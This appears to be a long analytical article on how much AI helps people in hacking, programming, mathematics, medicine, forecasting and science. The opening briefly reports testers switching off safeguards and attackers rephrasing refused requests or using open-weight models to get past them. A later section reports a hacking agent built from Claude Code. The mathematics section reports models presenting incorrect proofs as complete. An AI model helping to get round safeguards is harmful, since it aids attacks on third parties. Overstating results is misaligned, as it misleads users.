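AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so ordinary users would not get the same results. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get round these safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can rephrase a request that fails, or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. In its 2025 tests, AISI found open-weight models six to ten months behind the best models at hacking, and later tests found a smaller gap. AISI cautioned that it could not tell from these measurements whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos and GPT-5.5.

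### Real attacks in 2026

Attackers have used AI agents against real targets. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* analyses a campaign in which attackers built a semi-autonomous hacking agent from Claude Code, the program RAND also used in its retest. One campaign is not enough to establish how common such attacks are, or whether the attackers could have carried it out without AI.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a broader view because organisations report attacks to it. In early November 2026, its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents over the coming months. AI was already helping software companies find and fix far more flaws. The Linux kernel project, for example, had fixed more than a thousand in one month. But experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented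 rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that attackers were combining agent software, originally made for testing an organisation's own defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. According to the NCSC, these agents work faster and search more thoroughly than human attackers without such tools, and cost little to run at scale.

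The two statements are compatible, because AI-assisted attacks could rise quickly from a low base without much effect on the total, especially if attackers use AI for work they would previously have done by hand. The agency may also be recognising more of these attacks, since it describes the current tools as noisy and easy to detect. Without counts of attacks before and after September, it is hard to know how large the change was.

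The NCSC's description is also less alarming than the results from Zero Energy. It said that attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses, that the tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would otherwise lack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. AI was making known methods quicker and cheaper, which is different from enabling people to carry out attacks they could not have managed before. Faster attacks can still do serious harm, because a forgotten weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

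Based on its retest, RAND predicts that complete beginners will be able to exploit many systems that are missing security updates. The NCSC's evidence is consistent with this, but it does not separate beginners from experienced attackers. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use the agent software most prominent in the recent attacks, and many of these attackers could already hack before they had it.

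## Studies of AI's effect on programmers

RAND's hacking trial mainly tested whether people could complete an attack at all. Most studies of programmers recruit people who can already write the software and measure whether AI makes them faster. The results have changed direction more than once, and not always because the models improved.

The earliest studies tested GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. In *Expectation vs. Experience*, Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022) watched 24 people write short programs with and without it. Copilot did not clearly save them time or help more of them finish, though most preferred to have it. Peng and colleagues (2023) later reported that programmers with Copilot completed a task in 56% less time than those without it.

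The second result did not really overturn the first. Both studies tested Copilot, but the tasks differed, and the first study's sample of 24 could easily have missed a substantial time saving. Becker, Rush and colleagues point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that Peng and colleagues gave everyone the same small task, a very basic web server that had to pass automatic tests the programmers could see. Models had probably learned from many similar programs, so the task may have made the AI look more helpful than it would be on other work.

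### METR's first trial

Becker and colleagues ran a trial at METR with tasks closer to ordinary work. They recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed real bugs to fix and features to add, 246 tasks in all, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

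Every developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between people could not explain the result. The developers defined their tasks before the random assignment, and the trial measured how long they took to finish them. Counting lines of code or submitted changes instead can make productivity look higher when the code is just wordier or the same work is split into smaller pieces.

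Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Because the interval excludes zero, this is evidence that access to AI slowed these developers down, not a null result. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts 38%.

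The developers could ignore the AI whenever they thought it would not help, so the slowdown suggests that they often misjudged when to use it, though their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

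Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the developers' tacit knowledge. The trial was too small to measure how much each factor contributed. The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed by about as much as the others, so inexperience with it probably doesn't explain the slowdown.

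Several of these factors would matter less in a new project or in code the programmer had never seen. Becker and colleagues say their result is compatible with large time savings in those settings. Copilot could therefore have sped up the web server task even if later, better models slowed experts down in their own code.

### The follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, some from smaller and younger projects. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results the following February.

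| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning developers | Late 2025, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in task time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

On these estimates, a job that takes an hour without AI would have taken 71 minutes with it in the first trial and 49 minutes for the returning developers in the second. But the intervals for both groups in the second trial include zero, so neither result establishes that AI saved time.

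There is better evidence that something changed between the trials. If the true effect of AI had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between the original estimate and the estimate for returning developers only about 2% of the time. This rough calculation treats the two estimates as independent and both intervals as 95% intervals. It doesn't prove that the newer models caused the change, because six of the original developers did not return and those who did may have chosen different kinds of task.

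*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the published data and estimated a time saving of about 6% overall and 25% for the developer who gained most. Even a 25% saving is far from the transformation that some programmers described.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR considers its follow-up very weak evidence about the size of the effect, mainly because of which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to join a study that required them to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR that they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding issues that AI could finish "in just 2 hours" but that would take 20 hours by hand.

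Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four. The average saving is 23%, but if the developer submits only the six tasks with the 5% saving, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of 5%.

The lower pay of $50 an hour probably made these problems worse, because it compensated developers less for giving up a tool they like. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, so they could not easily say how long any one task had taken.

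METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true effect. This is plausible, but it partly depends on developers knowing which tasks AI would speed up, and in the first trial their beliefs about AI were wrong by about 40 percentage points. TFD's analysis slightly supports METR's argument. AI saved 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest. However, TFD chose that cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference, so the true gap may be smaller. When TFD made the deliberately generous assumption that half the relevant tasks and developers were missing and resembled the ones AI had helped most, the estimated saving rose to 20%.

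METR described the result less cautiously in its *Progress Report* (2026), which says the new data suggest that recent models "cause material acceleration". The developers' interviews and behaviour make this likely, but the measured times alone do not establish it.

Surveys don't need a comparison group because they ask people to estimate how they would have done without AI. In spring 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They also said that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. That estimate came from different people and concerned value instead of time, so the two results do not strictly conflict. Still, METR examined seven people who had reported at least tenfold gains. It could see the work of two of them and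 was confident that both had overstated their gains.

The speedup from AI can differ from the gain in the value of people's work, because people choose different tasks once they have AI. A researcher might use it to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days, but without AI the researcher might sensibly have skipped the chart. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) therefore expects the speedup to be smallest on the tasks people did before AI and largest on the tasks they do now, with the gain in value between the two. A trial in which people choose their own tasks may measure the speedup on a mix of tasks somewhere between the old and the new, which makes even a precise result hard to interpret.

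### Measuring uplift when it is large

Programmers will readily give up an AI tool for an experiment when it saves them little time. Once it saves a lot, those who benefit most refuse to work without it, and the comparison group shrinks or becomes unrepresentative. Nobody can then repeat the original trial properly, so a null result can stand even after the conditions that produced it have changed.

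Paying developers solves only part of the problem. If a job takes two hours with AI and 20 without, a researcher paying $50 an hour spends $100 on the job with AI and $1,000 without it. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks but more reason to refuse to take part, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect.

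Biology trials have had less of this problem because their participants are mostly novices who agree to do an assigned task, and so do not have to give up a tool they rely on in their own jobs. But if AI becomes a normal part of looking anything up, comparison groups in biology will also become harder to recruit, and participants will be more tempted to use AI secretly, as Paskov and colleagues' interviewees feared.

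*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes timing only people who use AI and estimating how long each task would take without it, instead of using a comparison group. Testing a new model on 50 one-hour tasks this way would cost roughly $10,000. The method's weakness is that it relies on an assumption about the unaided time, which is the hardest thing to know. METR's first trial showed that people can forecast their working times fairly well on two-hour tasks, but nobody has shown that they can do so for 80-hour tasks.

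In November 2026, METR tried another approach in a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). All participants had AI and worked on the same task, so no one had to work without AI or could withhold tasks. They had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing AI model further training) run as fast as possible. METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast.

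The pilot compares one model with another, so it does not directly measure uplift over working alone. But it suggests that Fable 5 gave some help on this task. If Fable 5 gave none, Opus 4.6 must have slowed people to little more than half their unaided speed, a much larger slowdown than METR found with the tools of early 2025.

It is less clear how far the result extends to other work. Running time is easy to measure, so an agent can try a change, see whether it helped and try again, but many programming jobs have no such score. A fixed task is also less realistic than the work in METR's first trial, which was more informative than the web server experiment because of its realism.

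### What agents complete alone

The evidence of rapid progress is much stronger for agents working without a programmer. METR measures this progress using mostly software-related tasks, which it also times skilled people doing. A model's time horizon is how long those people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's first report on the measure, estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

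By early 2026, less than a year later, METR considered the test "nearly saturated". The best models were solving so much of it that it could no longer measure them well, even though METR had added tasks longer than the original ones, most of which took people eight hours or less. In April, METR announced early results from a separate benchmark, MirrorCode, in which agents completed some coding tasks that would take a person weeks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these abilities were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

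The time horizon of any one model is only approximate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. So the speed of progress is better established than the claim that a given model can do, say, an eight-hour task.

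These figures make the result of METR's first trial less surprising. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, while the developers' tasks took two hours on average, so the model could not have done most of them reliably alone. Becker and colleagues also had early evidence that agents using this model could often write the core of a solution in the same projects but left out tests or documentation, or broke the project's style rules. An experienced developer who had to find and fix these problems might well have worked faster by starting from scratch.

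Automatic scoring tends to miss such faults. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, runs tests on agents' fixes for real problems in open-source projects. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers of those projects would reject about half of the fixes that passed. An agent can therefore score well on the benchmark and still leave someone with a lot of work before the code is usable. Faster coding also may not lead to more finished software, since people still have to review and release it.

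Agents also have much more difficulty with whole projects for paying clients. The Remote Labor Index tests them on freelance jobs, including web applications but also architecture, animation and audio. According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter, the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, when Fable 5 set the record, but agents still failed about five jobs in six. The Center for AI Safety, which published the update, also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge calibrated on older models. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the AI judge was far too generous to the two newest models.

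### How coding compares with hacking

The most informative kind of reversal would come from repeating the same test with newer models. METR's follow-up comes close, but its results are consistent with no time savings, and the people and tasks in the sample had changed. Agents provide stronger evidence of a reversal, because they now complete many tasks on their own that the models in the first trial could not. Together with the fixed-task pilot, this makes it likely that current AI saves experienced developers time, but nobody has measured how much it saves them across their ordinary work.

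RAND's retest left less doubt, because an agent that retrieves the hidden text has finished the challenge. A programmer who receives working code from an agent may still have to understand it, correct it and persuade colleagues to accept it. Autonomous success is good evidence of uplift in programming only when little of this work remains.

Coding also fits premise 1 poorly. A trial had found a large benefit two years before METR found a slowdown, so the history looks like an early null result followed by a reversal only if one starts with METR. AI's performance did change quickly on a difficult kind of work, in which experts worked with large codebases they already knew.

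One reason AI did badly there was its lack of tacit knowledge, which critics also expect to hold it back in a laboratory. Progress since then shows that this obstacle can weaken, but a chatbot advising a novice in a wet lab has no equivalent to a coding agent's ability to read the entire codebase and test its own changes. The programmers in METR's trials were also experts trying to work faster, so even a large time saving for them would be weak evidence of whether AI can help beginners do something they otherwise couldn't.

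## Mathematics, medical diagnosis and forecasting

In hacking and programming, the clearest evidence of progress comes from agents working alone, and studies of people working with AI have been slower to show gains. Mathematics, medical diagnosis and forecasting also each had an early disappointing result. Researchers have mostly tested AI on its own in mathematics and forecasting, while in medicine they have compared doctors using a model with the model on its own.

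### Proofs at the mathematical olympiads

By early 2025, models rivalled top students in contests that mark only the final answer. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could also write proofs, which must justify every step. The researchers used the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and ran the first models within hours of their release, so those models could not have learned the solutions in training. Each model attempted every problem four times, and judges with olympiad experience marked the proofs out of a total of 42 points.

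Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model available before the problems became public that did noticeably better, with 10.3 points, or about 25%. The researchers later tested newer models, and a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 did best among these, with 12.6 points, or 30%. The models almost always presented their attempts as complete solutions, whether or not the attempts were correct.

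That July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Their models solved five of the six problems, exactly enough for a gold medal. Petrov and colleagues had used different problems, but they rate problems from the IMO's shortlist as about equally hard, so an easier exam does not explain the jump.

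Better models were only part of the cause. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that some models already on sale did fairly well on the same problems. With four attempts at each, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one of medium difficulty and earned significant partial credit on two easier ones. Other researchers reached gold-medal level with publicly available models by having them repeatedly check and rewrite their own proofs. The spring test marked each attempt as it stood, so it probably underestimated what existing models could do.

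The early result was also narrower than it looked. Petrov and colleagues showed that general-purpose models wrote poor proofs in ordinary language, but this was not a limit on AI in mathematics as a whole. In 2024, before they published, Google DeepMind had already come within a point of an IMO gold medal with systems that combined language models and formal proof software.

By July 2026, a system built on an openly released model could reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an official entry built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. It scored 30 points, one above the gold cutoff, without internet access or proof software. The system made 384 attempts at each problem in the first round alone. Versions of the same model then graded each attempt 16 times, and the system rewrote the most promising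 ones. The grading was good, but it overestimated the final entry's score at about 32 points because it gave too much credit to two proofs that earned one point each from the official graders.

Some of the researchers behind *Proof or Bluff?* have since retired their olympiad tests and now draw questions from new research papers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) puts the best model's expected score on these tests at 80.6%, up from just under 20% a year earlier. One of the tests gives models false statements to prove. In its August 2026 edition, the leading model, GPT-6.1 Sol, never claimed to have proved one, so the false confidence of 2025 has also faded, at least in that model. The best open model still sometimes claims to have proved them. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model solved six or seven of a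 separate set of ten research problems in June 2026.

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) also lists the announcement. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Because an expert guided the model, the proof is strong evidence of what the model can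 do but not of what it would do for a beginner.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a system can generate hundreds of proofs, check each one for errors and discard the bad ones, all on a computer. A doctor may wait days to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and a forecaster may wait months.

### Doctors with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 25 American doctors had access to GPT-4 alongside their usual resources and 25 others worked without it. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. The cases had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have memorised them. Graders who did not know which doctors had used AI gave credit for the final diagnosis, plausible alternatives, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps.

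The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better. With an interval that wide, the trial would have detected a true gain of 4 points only about a quarter of the time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, correctly concludes that the result rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

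Goh and colleagues also gave the cases to GPT-4 without a doctor, and its median score was 92%. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the doctors who had only ordinary resources. The doctors who had GPT-4 gained little or nothing from it, though they might have done much better if they had submitted its answers unchanged.

The size of this gap is uncertain. The model's score comes from three runs through six cases, and the confidence interval for its lead is 2 to 30 points. The researchers had refined their prompt in advance, while a fifth of the doctors with access to GPT-4 had never used it. The scoring may also have favoured the model because it readily writes long, complete answers. GPT-4 did only part of a doctor's job, because clinicians had already questioned and examined the patients, ordered tests and summarised the findings.

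The reason the doctors did not benefit matters more for prediction than the exact size of the gap. They may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. According to the review, the trial tested none of these explanations. If poor prompting was the cause, practice would help, and so would models that need less careful instructions. But if doctors reject good advice because they trust their own judgment more, a better model could leave their scores almost unchanged.

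### Whether doctors gain now

Doctors and students have gained from AI in several other studies, though not in all of them, and the first clear gain came with GPT-4, the same model used in the diagnosis trial. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a trial that began one day after the diagnosis trial, at the same three institutions. In it, 92 doctors answered questions about what to do for a patient, which often have no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored roughly six percentage points higher. GPT-4 already helped similar doctors with this part of their work, so its lack of a clear effect on diagnosis did not show that the AI of 2023 was too weak to help doctors.

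Less experienced people may gain more from AI. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a model chose the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, 85.3% of the students with a model got it right and none of the others did. The effect was far larger than in the 2023 trial, but the participants were students, and few of them could have known rheumatology well.

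*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* describes a similar effect. In the study, 28 doctors diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease before and after seeing a model's suggestions. Their scores rose, and the gap between junior doctors and specialists was no longer significant. But the study had no comparison group, so some doctors might have improved just by looking at a case a second time.

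How a model presents its advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compares several formats in radiology and finds that the format made a large difference. Doctors who saw the model's standard answer were 5 points more accurate than those without AI, and doctors who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate. Neither gain was statistically significant, and both confidence intervals included a small loss. The effect of format suggests that a null result in one trial may reflect the tool's design as much as the model's knowledge.

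None of these studies repeated the 2023 diagnosis test with a newer model, so the original null result has not been cleanly reversed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, published in September 2026, still describes the evidence as mixed on whether language models improve doctors' performance. It is more accurate to say that AI helps some clinicians with some tasks than to say that doctors in general now diagnose better with it.

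### Forecasting tournaments

A model cannot have read the outcome of a future event in its training data. *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (Schoenegger and Park, 2023) therefore tested GPT-4 in a three-month tournament on Metaculus, a website where people forecast world events. The paper compared GPT-4's forecasts with the median human forecast on 23 yes-or-no questions, such as whether American car workers would strike by a certain date.

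The study measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. GPT-4 averaged 0.20 and the crowd 0.07. GPT-4 was significantly worse than the crowd, which is a negative finding. The null result is that GPT-4 was not significantly better than answering 50% every time. With only 23 questions, the study could easily have missed real skill.

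By late 2025, language models were forecasting more accurately than the general public. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test, compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, GPT-4.5 has a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

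Metaculus has also run tournaments between a team of the best AI forecasting programs, or bots, and a team of ten professional forecasters. In the scores below, from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, zero means the teams were equally accurate and a negative number means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | Professionals significantly better? |
|---|---|---|
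| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The first four results showed no sign that the bots were catching up. Metaculus was surprised by the lack of a trend, and noted that the scores were noisy enough to be consistent with several different trends. The gap then almost vanished within a year. A run of disappointing results is therefore weak evidence that the next one will disappoint, particularly when each test is small.

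The summer 2026 result does not rule out a real gap, since its p-value implies a confidence interval from about 7 points worse than the professionals to 6 points better. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

In 2023, Schoenegger and Park gave GPT-4 a single prompt and recorded one forecast per question, whereas the best recent bots search the news and combine the answers of several models. Metaculus also enters its own simple bots, whose prompt has stayed much the same since 2024. These bots reached the top ten in earlier tournaments, but none did in spring 2026, which suggests that developers are gaining a good deal from the software they build around the models.

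### The dispute over parity with the best forecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. It also reported that a system from Cassi AI had ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, the first named system to do so. These questions often concern one-off events, and forecasting such events takes more judgment than extending a series of economic data.

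Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison is between improving software and an old human score. The institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round for autumn 2026. The company's other main objection has weakened. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* pointed out that superforecasters still led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions in April, but Cassi AI's system had overtaken them on those questions by July.

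ForecastBench's market questions have a flaw that affects both sides, because they show forecasters the current market price. That price is already a good prediction, so a forecaster that merely copies it will score well. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the site, human and AI, had done worse than the price and that none had reliably beaten it. As of August 2026, still none had, although the Cassi AI system and the superforecasters' median both came close.

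Some earlier claims of parity were weaker still. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes one that relied on questions whose answers were already known, which the system might have found while searching the web. The researchers who made the claim also tested the system on 64 live markets, but conceded that these were too few to distinguish its performance from the market's. The Metaculus tournaments avoid both the old human baseline and the risk of leaked answers, so they are better evidence that the best bots are now close to professional forecasters.

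The forecaster Robert de Neufville doubted in 2025 that models could compete with the best people, but he has since changed his mind. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the question, but his reason bears on the argument about biology. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) explains that models lack the tacit knowledge of how things tend to go that people acquire by living. He now thinks this matters less than he had supposed, because people often use judgment as a shortcut when a full analysis would take too long, and a model can do the full analysis. In forecasting, AI seems to have partly compensated for its lack of tacit knowledge without acquiring it. This was possible because written records contain much of what a forecaster needs.

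### Whether AI alone improves first

The diagnosis trial suggests that models become good at a task before they make people better at it. RAND's hacking studies fit this pattern, since people with chatbots mostly failed at challenges that agents soon solved. If this order were reliable, a model's performance alone would give early warning of uplift.

But AI sometimes helps people with a task before it can do the task alone. Programmers finished a small web server faster with Copilot years before agents could take on long software jobs. Novices with GPT-4o reportedly did far better on long biology questions than GPT-4o did alone. The tournaments and olympiads can't help show which usually comes first, because they compare AI with people and don't measure how much people improve when they use it. De Neufville adds that top forecasters already use AI for research, so the human scores in such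 comparisons may also reflect some help from AI.

The order probably depends on how much of the task the model can do. If it can produce the whole answer, as GPT-4 could with a written case, a user does best by accepting that answer and may lose accuracy by overruling it. If it can do only some of the steps, a person who can do the rest may benefit long before the model could finish the task alone. Tests in biology have also found a gap between models' scores and their users' results, but a novice in a wet lab cannot close it by copying the model's answer.

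## Where a later or physical step held gains back

When AI speeds up only one part of a job, the rest limits how much faster the whole job gets. If getting advice takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it instant, the project still takes 70% as long as before, so a person can finish about 1.4 times as many projects in a year.

More generally, if a step takes a fraction *p* of the total time and AI makes it *s* times faster, the new total is 1 − *p* + *p*/*s* of the old one. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If advice takes 30% of a project's time, making it ten times faster cuts the project to 73% of its original length, and making it instant would save only another 3 percentage points. This limit gives critics of the argument about biology a reason to expect slow change even while models improve quickly.

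### More code than finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, interactive agents that write code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents that work unsupervised.

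Together, the three generations raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 180%. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions of the software) rose by 30%. These figures slightly exaggerate the contrast between commits and releases, because the researchers could not isolate what autonomous agents added to releases. Without those agents, commits still rose by 140%.

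The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted each of the first two kinds of tool. A pull request is a proposed change that other developers can review before it is added to the project.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
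| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Results varied a lot between tools. Users of OpenAI's Codex changed almost nine times as many lines of code as before but released almost exactly as much software, while users of Claude Code released 29% more. Some of the extra lines are probably padding, but counting releases would miss an improvement if developers put more into each release.

Unlike METR's trials, this study did not assign AI at random, and developers may adopt new tools just as they get busy. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a packaging tool that does not use AI. Their commits settled about 23% above the earlier level, compared with 109% for adopters of interactive agents, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of the rise in coding.

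The gains shrank further by the time software reached users. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of each month's new apps did not rise, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The researchers cannot tell whether the additional apps are poor or whether people have not found them yet.

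### Code review as the bottleneck

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, looked for the bottleneck inside companies, using records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The events included code changes, project tasks and calendar entries. Because firms adopted AI at different times, the researchers could compare changes at firms that had adopted it with changes at firms that had not yet. The comparison assumes that the firms would have changed in similar ways without AI.

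After firms adopted agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the number of tasks and larger projects that firms completed did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. The tasks do not seem to have grown either, since the researchers found no change in their expected duration. Colleagues took longer to review code, left more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

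So the data, which run into 2026, show clear gains in coding but a null result for finished work. This is a problem for premise 2, because newer models can overturn a null result on one step while a null result on the final product remains.

But code review is work on a computer, and agents have already begun to take on later parts of the process. Demirer and colleagues built a simple model of software production and fitted it to the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means extra code is a poor replacement for the human work needed to turn it into a product. Even unlimited code would produce only a limited amount of additional software in such a model.

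But when Demirer and colleagues applied the model to interactive agents, it underpredicted the increases in files changed, commits and pull requests by roughly two-thirds, probably because agents also help with tasks after the code is written. A forecaster who had measured the bottleneck with the old tool and assumed it would not change would have underestimated the effect of agents. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between coding and releases to narrow if AI takes over more of the later steps.

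### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Some later steps in science are much harder to move onto a computer. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

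A backlog of untested ideas can grow even if testing has not slowed. If a group can test ten ideas a month and AI raises the number it produces from 12 to 20, the queue grows by ten a month instead of two. The queue would still grow if AI also sped up testing somewhat, as long as the number of ideas rose faster. The survey is therefore evidence that testing has not kept up with ideas, but it does not show that scientists are making no more discoveries than before.

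Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44% of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. Physical work is only part of the reason. In Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, nearly a quarter of respondents name physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. Nearly half of those who save time with AI also spend more than a quarter of that time checking its answers. In much of biology, checking an answer means running the experiment, whereas a mathematician may only need to read a proof.

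The survey has weaknesses. Hall notes that the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The answers are also the scientists' own estimates, and the programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Codreanu told Gamble that the survey did not examine the quality of the untested hypotheses, so some of the backlog may not be worth testing.

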